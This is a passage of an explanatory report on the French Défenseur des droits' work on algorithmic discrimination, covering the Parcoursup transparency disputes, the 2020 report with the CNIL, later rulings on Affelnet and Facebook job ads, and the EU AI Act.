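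The office had dealt with disabled applicants separately, on its own initiative, in decision 2018-323 of 21 December 2018. It asked the ministry to make support for them effective and to ensure that commissions did not penalise them for an atypical school career. The ministry largely agreed, and applicants can now add a form describing the support they had at school. It did not adopt the office's proposal for priority places in each académie, which would have spared disabled applicants the wait until the end of the procedure.

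### What the courts decided

A decree of 26 March 2019 required courses to publish their general criteria for examining applications. This met part of Toubon's demand, but general criteria do not include the weights. On 8 April the office issued another decision, 2019-099, on the lack of transparency in how Parcoursup allocated places.

Meanwhile UNEF went to court to obtain the local algorithms. It had asked the Université des Antilles for its method and source code, and the administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand them over. The court reasoned that the 2018 exemption limited only what applicants could obtain, so everyone else kept the ordinary right to see administrative documents. The Conseil d'État disagreed, ruling on 12 June 2019 (no. 427916) that Parliament had given only applicants a right of access, and only to the criteria and methods used on their own applications.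 Universities remained free to publish more.

The Cour des comptes called for the repeal of the exemption in February 2020. It doubted that the commissions were really juries, since the head of the institution takes the decision. It also found that courses' published expectations did not always match the settings their commissions used, and that commissions were relying more and more on software for the preliminary ranking. This growing use of software, despite the exemption, is awkward for Vidal's argument that secrecy would protect human judgement from automation.

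UNEF had also asked the universities of La Réunion and Corsica for their algorithms. Those cases led the Conseil d'État to refer the exemption to the Conseil constitutionnel, which ruled on 3 April 2020 (decision 2020-834 QPC). For the first time, the judges recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, based on article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. Parliament can limit this right in the general interest if the limits are proportionate.

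The Conseil constitutionnel held that the exemption met that test, so universities do not have to give applicants the detailed criteria before a decision. It accepted Parliament's view that, where an algorithm applies the criteria, setting them cannot be separated from assessing each candidate. Toubon had relied on a distinction between the two. The Conseil also took into account that universities can choose whether to use an algorithm and cannot base a decision on one alone. Applicants see the expectations and general criteria before they apply, and after a refusal they can ask how the university ranked and weighted those criteria.

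The Conseil attached one condition because it found that keeping the information from everyone except applicants after admissions had ended would be disproportionate. Once the national procedure is over, each institution must publish the criteria it used to examine applications and state to what extent it used algorithms. It can do this in a report, and it must respect candidates' privacy. The condition does not mention source code or the weight of each criterion.

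Toubon had wanted universities to publish their selection methods in time for applicants to use them. Under the ruling, applicants can read how a course chose its students the year before, which helps only if the course's admissions commission has not changed its method since.

### What changed on the platform

*L'accès aux formations du supérieur* (2023), a report by the Défenseur des droits, describes the office's main transparency recommendation as partly followed. The ministry had strengthened the duty to publish general criteria in advance, but had decided against making everything public. It had also removed applicants' names, addresses and ages from the files that commissions see. It had not removed their lycée, which, by Toubon's reasoning about the school map, still gave commissions a fair idea of where most applicants lived.

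The issue returned in the autumn of 2026, when pupils blockaded schools across France over class sizes, timetables and teaching conditions. On 5 October, with 400 to 500 schools still blocked, *Algorithmes « discriminatoires », système « opaque et hypocrite »* (Carbonnet, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had asked his ministers for more transparency on Parcoursup.

Three weeks later the government promised to replace the platform in 2028. The Ministère de l'Education nationale's *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe* (2026) also commits the state to making every course's criteria public and understandable from the 2027 admissions round. According to *La France annonce la fin de Parcoursup* (2026), applicants should receive an explanation of each refusal in June 2027, and a guidance tool using artificial intelligence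 is among the ideas for the new system. The announcement does not specify whether the published criteria will include the weights, which would give applicants most of what Toubon asked for in 2019.

24matins' *Parcoursup promis à la sortie, mais la colère lycéenne demeure* (2026) reported that Philippe Baptiste, the higher education minister, said some of Parcoursup's settings could not change without a new law. A reform committee met on 9 November, and its first recommendations were due by the end of the month. Youth organisations refused to take part alongside the right-wing student union UNI and far-right members of Parliament, according to Le Café pédagogique's *Comité Parcoursup* (2026).

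On 18 November François-Noël Buffet, Défenseur des droits since July, presented a report on children's rights in the digital age. LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026) quotes its sixteenth recommendation, which asks the two education ministries to guarantee that universities actually publish the criteria of their local algorithms and that people have an effective role in allocating places. Buffet asked the ministry to remove the applicant's lycée as a criterion, whereas Toubon had asked it to consider a ban.

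## The 2020 report with the CNIL and Toubon's position on automated decisions

By early 2020, the Défenseur des droits had dealt with algorithms case by case, first in checks on welfare recipients and then in university admissions. At the end of May, weeks before Toubon left, it published its first general report on how algorithms can discriminate, *Algorithmes : prévenir l'automatisation des discriminations*, written in partnership with the CNIL.

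The Digital Republic Act had given CNIL the task of leading a public debate on the ethics of digital technology. The debate led to a report, published on 15 December 2017, on how humans could stay in control of algorithms. CNIL proposed the principles that an algorithm should respect its users' interests and that organisations should keep checking systems whose behaviour can change. The 2020 report applied both principles to discrimination, which is the Défenseur des droits' field.

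The two authorities held a seminar for researchers, lawyers and developers on 28 and 29 May 2020. The Défenseur des droits' press statement *Algorithmes et discriminations* (2020) presented the recommendations on 31 May. The CNIL published the report on 2 June, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

The English version, *Algorithms* (Defender of Rights, 2020), is a ten-page review of existing research and contains no new investigation. The office acknowledged that most of the available studies covered systems in the United States, where organisations used algorithms more widely and under looser rules. The report is therefore more useful for understanding how discrimination can arise than for judging how much of it there was in France.

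### How an algorithm comes to discriminate

An algorithm appears to treat people equally because it applies the same criteria and weights to everyone. Designers sometimes deliberately include a protected characteristic, which French law allows in a few cases, such as age for a bank loan, if its use is proportionate to a legitimate purpose. But the office thought discrimination usually came about in less visible ways.

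One cause is data in which some groups hardly appear. The office's main example was facial analysis software that made more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people. It attributed these errors to training data dominated by white men. In a footnote, it reported that Amazon's Rekognition had error rates of 35% for darker-skinned women, 12% for darker-skinned men, 7% for lighter-skinned women and 1% for lighter-skinned men.

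Those figures come from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, not Amazon. Each figure is the highest error rate for that group among the three. The software was tested on its ability to classify faces as male or female, not to recognise individuals. Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to the companies' training data, so the office's explanation was plausible but unproven. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested Amazon's software in 2019, it made errors for about 31% of darker-skinned women and none for lighter-skinned men.

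Data can also be complete and still record past discrimination. If women have held fewer senior jobs, a recruitment algorithm trained on that record may rate women as less suited to them. This example was hypothetical, but the office's *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) describes a real system from Austria. In 2019 the Austrian employment agency developed a model to score jobseekers' chances of finding work. Being a woman, disabled or over 30 lowered the score, and having children lowered it for women but not for men. People in the lowest group got less help from the agency. Such a model can be accurate and still do harm, because mothers get less help on the grounds that employers are reluctant to hire them. The agency dropped the model after public criticism, although it had been ruled lawful on appeal.

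Removing a protected characteristic from the data does not prevent discrimination, because other data can stand in for it. The American retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases of 25 products. A learning algorithm can find such combinations without anyone intending it to. The office also cited its own Parcoursup case, in which an applicant's lycée could indicate where they lived and, indirectly, their origin.

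People's judgements can introduce bias as well. Researchers in the United States found that systems for detecting hate speech were 1.5 times as likely to flag messages by African Americans as messages by other people. The systems had learned from messages that people had labelled as offensive, and they were poor at interpreting slang and sarcasm.

Finally, a system's results can become its next training data, as the office had warned in 2017 about fraud checks. Its example in 2020 was PredPol, an American program that police forces used to predict where crime was likely and send patrols there. The program sends officers back to neighbourhoods they have already patrolled heavily, where they record more offences that feed its next predictions. The office explained how this could entrench inequality, but gave no measurement of how far it had.

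### Why victims rarely notice

A person rejected by an algorithm sees only their own result. To find out whether the algorithm disadvantages women, for example, they would need the results of many men and women with similar applications. Even the organisation using the system may not have made that comparison. An algorithm also applies its bias to every application, unlike a biased recruiter, whose decisions vary from day to day.

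This partly explains why the office received few complaints about algorithms. In 2024 it reported that people usually contested the decision they had received, not the process behind it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how common the problem is.

The office's example of a successful challenge was SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to predict who might commit benefit or tax fraud. Several associations took the state to court over it. At the hearing, the government acknowledged that SyRI targeted districts with more benefit recipients, although there was no evidence of more benefit fraud there.

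On 5 February 2020 the court in The Hague held that SyRI breached the right to private and family life under article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because it was not transparent enough. The court did not decide whether SyRI also breached the restrictions on automated decisions in article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. It saw a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It could not check whether the safeguards were adequate because the state had not disclosed how the model worked. The ruling is therefore a stronger precedent on transparency than on discrimination.

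### What the office asked for

The office wanted data specialists to learn about discrimination law, and it wanted people who buy or use algorithms to learn enough about them to question their results. It also called for European research, including on "fair learning", which means designing algorithms to treat people equally and be explainable as well as accurate.

The report's most detailed recommendations were on transparency. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 (misdated to 2018 in the report's English version) already required French administrations to explain algorithmic decisions about individuals. The Defender of Rights wanted similar duties for private companies, and for algorithms that do not themselves make decisions or use personal data. This would have covered a risk score that only selects people for a check. The Defender also wanted third parties to have access to the criteria,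 because researchers and associations can compare results across a group, which an individual usually cannot do.

The office was also concerned about human review. France prohibited fully automated administrative decisions about individuals in 1978, but a 2018 law allowed them if the administration keeps control of the algorithm, tells people that it has used one, and does not use sensitive data, such as health data. A person must also intervene if someone appeals. If an official takes part in the original decision, however, the decision counts as only partly automated, and the ban on sensitive data does not apply in the same way. An administration can therefore gain from having an official approve whatever the computer produces. The office said that human involvement must not be symbolic, but did not define what would be enough.

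The office also wanted organisations to assess the risk of discrimination before using an algorithm. Its model was Canada, where federal institutions complete a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for some uses of personal data. The office suggested either explicitly including discrimination risks in that assessment or making assessments compulsory for all algorithmic processing. The second option would be very broad, since French authorities count even a spreadsheet that calculates a benefit as an algorithm. After deployment, organisations would have to monitor an algorithm's effects, as drug companies monitor side effects.

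The CNIL had already called for training, research and more understandable systems in 2017. The 2020 report went beyond the office's welfare and Parcoursup recommendations by including private companies and recommending that systems be assessed for discrimination before use and monitored afterwards.

The office left open whether the rules should depend on how risky a system was, as the European Commission had proposed that February, and whether audits or accreditation would protect people well enough. It also asked how anyone could prove that an algorithm had discriminated.

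### The case for algorithms

Two months earlier, the French think tank Institut Montaigne had published a more optimistic report, *Algorithmes* (2020). It argued that algorithms could reduce discrimination as well as spread it. People are often inconsistent and biased without realising it, whereas using an algorithm requires an organisation to write down its rules and lets it measure the results.

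Most courses on Parcoursup use the ministry's tool to rank applicants, but Sciences Po Bordeaux built its own. It ranks applicants partly by how far their marks exceed their class average, and favours scholarship holders and pupils from lycées in a programme that widens access to higher education. In 2023, pupils from that programme made up 19% of its shortlist, compared with 3% under the ministry's tool. Scholarship holders made up 12%, compared with 5%. Because the university deliberately favoured both groups, the results show that an algorithm can be designed to help them, not that algorithms are naturally fairer than people.

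Institut Montaigne also discussed how definitions of fairness can conflict, a problem the Défenseur des droits had largely avoided. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the experience the employer wants. If the employer hires everyone with that experience, it hires 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To hire 40% of each, it would have to reject ten experienced men and hire ten women without the experience. The first rule treats individuals with the same experience alike, and the second gives both groups the same success rate. No algorithm can do both with these applicants. Under the 2008 discrimination law, a court would probably first ask whether the job really required the experience.

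The two bodies agreed on training, testing and stricter standards where algorithms affect important rights. But Institut Montaigne opposed a general law on algorithmic bias because it thought such a law could block innovation without solving the problem. It also thought the state could not realistically check every algorithm in advance. It preferred enforcing existing law and adding rules for particular sectors.

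It also proposed that organisations collect protected information, such as sex or social origin, from a sample of people, solely to test for bias. This is sensitive in France, where the state has traditionally avoided classifying citizens by origin. But without such information, an organisation has difficulty finding out whether its algorithm disadvantages a particular group.

### What Toubon said himself

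The May 2020 press statement does not quote Toubon. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he also did not mention the algorithms report on 1 July, when he reviewed his six years in office before the law committee. He called the 2019 report on online procedures the most important the office had produced. His views on automated decisions are known mainly from his remarks on particular systems and from the decisions he signed.

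At that hearing he described how the company running paid parking in Paris had left disabled people out of its software. Their disability cards entitled them to park free, but they still received penalty notices. On Parcoursup, he said the Conseil constitutionnel had partly followed the office, and that he expected universities to become transparent eventually. He called transparency "indispensable" to prevent young people from being shut out of the best universities because of their origins.

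He also told deputies that most discrimination was indirect and unintentional, and came from neutral measures applied in an unequal society. He was talking about discrimination in general, but the 2020 report explained algorithmic bias in much the same way.

Two of his proposals relate to the problem of proof. In civil cases, once someone presents facts suggesting discrimination, the other side must justify what it did. Toubon wanted a similar rule in criminal cases, because the courts had tried only one criminal discrimination case the year before. He also wanted victims to be able to form a group and sue together, whereas the 2016 law on collective actions allowed only unions and approved associations to bring them. Group actions suit cases about algorithms well because the evidence usually lies in the results for a whole group, though the people affected would still have to find one another.

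Toubon disagreed with the approach to ethnic statistics behind Institut Montaigne's proposal, though he was not discussing algorithms. He said the office did not need ethnic statistics, and that existing surveys and data on parents' country of birth were enough for an active policy against discrimination. Such surveys can show that a group has trouble finding work, but not whether a particular company's algorithm rejects people from that group.

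The office also listed two opinions on bills among its earlier work on algorithms. Opinion 18-26, of 31 October 2018, concerned a justice reform, and opinion 19-11, of 5 September 2019, concerned a bioethics bill. Under the resulting laws, online mediation services cannot rely on an algorithm alone, and health professionals must tell patients when they use certain devices based on machine learning.

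### Human review in practice

In October 2024, under Claire Hédon, the office returned to the subject and found a case in which human review had apparently been missing. Affelnet assigns pupils to lycées using points for things such as school results. In 2021 it recorded a score of zero for one girl's results, and she was refused every lycée she had asked for in the first round. Her surprised parents asked for the data and discovered the mistake, which the authorities then corrected.

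A commission was supposed to help the education authority make these decisions, but when the office investigated, the authority could not show that the commission had done anything in the girl's case. The Défenseur des droits concluded that Affelnet decisions might be fully automated on a large scale. One case cannot establish that, but it shows that an obvious error could get through a process in which people were legally supposed to take part.

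The office also doubted that university commissions could examine every Parcoursup application. In 2018, the law degree at Paris I received 14,777 applications, and commissions had about a month to review them. Spending five minutes on each would take around 1,230 hours, a month of full-time work for about eight people.

This time the office explained what real human review requires. The official must have the authority and skills to change the result, and must think about each case rather than click "validate" every time. Even a capable official may trust the computer too much, or worry about having to justify a different decision to a superior. The office asked the government to set binding criteria. Failing that, it suggested treating a decision as fully automated whenever the algorithm's result was clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision.

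That test would cause its own difficulties, because many welfare systems use data on disability, which may count as sensitive health data, and fully automated decisions are banned from using sensitive data. The office therefore also asked for a review of whether the ban was appropriate. The ban does little against many forms of discrimination, because sex, poverty and being a single parent are protected grounds in discrimination law but not sensitive data under the GDPR.

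The EU's Court of Justice has since held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily. The office noted that this raised the question of whether the risk scores family benefit funds use to choose whom to check are also automated decisions.

Transparency had improved less than the office wanted. The 2016 law required administrations to publish the rules of their main algorithms, but many had not done so, and the law set no penalty. The office recommended adding one, along with a right to an explanation of every partly or fully automated administrative decision.

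### The Facebook ruling

On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur des droits ruled that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements indirectly discriminated by sex (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The campaign group Global Witness had brought the case with two French women's organisations, the Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*).

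Global Witness had placed job advertisements on Facebook and looked at who saw them. Facebook showed the mechanic ads mainly to men and the preschool teacher ads mainly to women. This gave one practical answer to the question of how to prove discrimination, which the office had left open in 2020. The campaigners did not need Facebook's code, because the pattern appeared in the results for the whole audience. However, the method works only if outsiders can run a test and see the results by sex. They cannot do that with a benefit fund's risk scores, and discrimination by origin would be much harder to test for.

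The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion in February 2025. According to KVIA, an American broadcaster, the institute found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. Once the campaigners had produced evidence of a pattern, Meta had to answer it. Lacroix (2020), in *Prévenir les discriminations résultant de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had likewise urged states not to place too heavy a burden of proof on victims.

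The French office gave Meta three months to set out corrective measures, according to Kumararajah in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. Meta rejected the ruling in November. The office had shown it could apply discrimination law to a large private platform, but it still could not make the platform change.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned several of the 2020 recommendations into law, though only for some systems. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include deciding on welfare benefits, admitting students and targeting job advertisements. Developers of these systems must manage risks to fundamental rights and monitor the systems once they are in use. They may also process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, much as Institut Montaigne had proposed.

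Under article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must identify who could be harmed and how, and plan for human oversight and complaints. Other private users have this duty mainly when they use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance. The office had wanted private companies to be covered too, but a company that uses AI to target job advertisements would not normally have to make this assessment.

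Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Unlike the older French data protection rules, this right does not depend on whether the decision was fully automated. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so the office wanted France to go further. The office was also concerned that public bodies could avoid the high-risk category by arguing that a system performed only a narrow or preparatory task, although that exception does not cover systems that profile individuals.

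Under the original text, most of these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for uses such as welfare, education and recruitment until December 2027 at the latest. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems that were already in use before the rules took effect into compliance.
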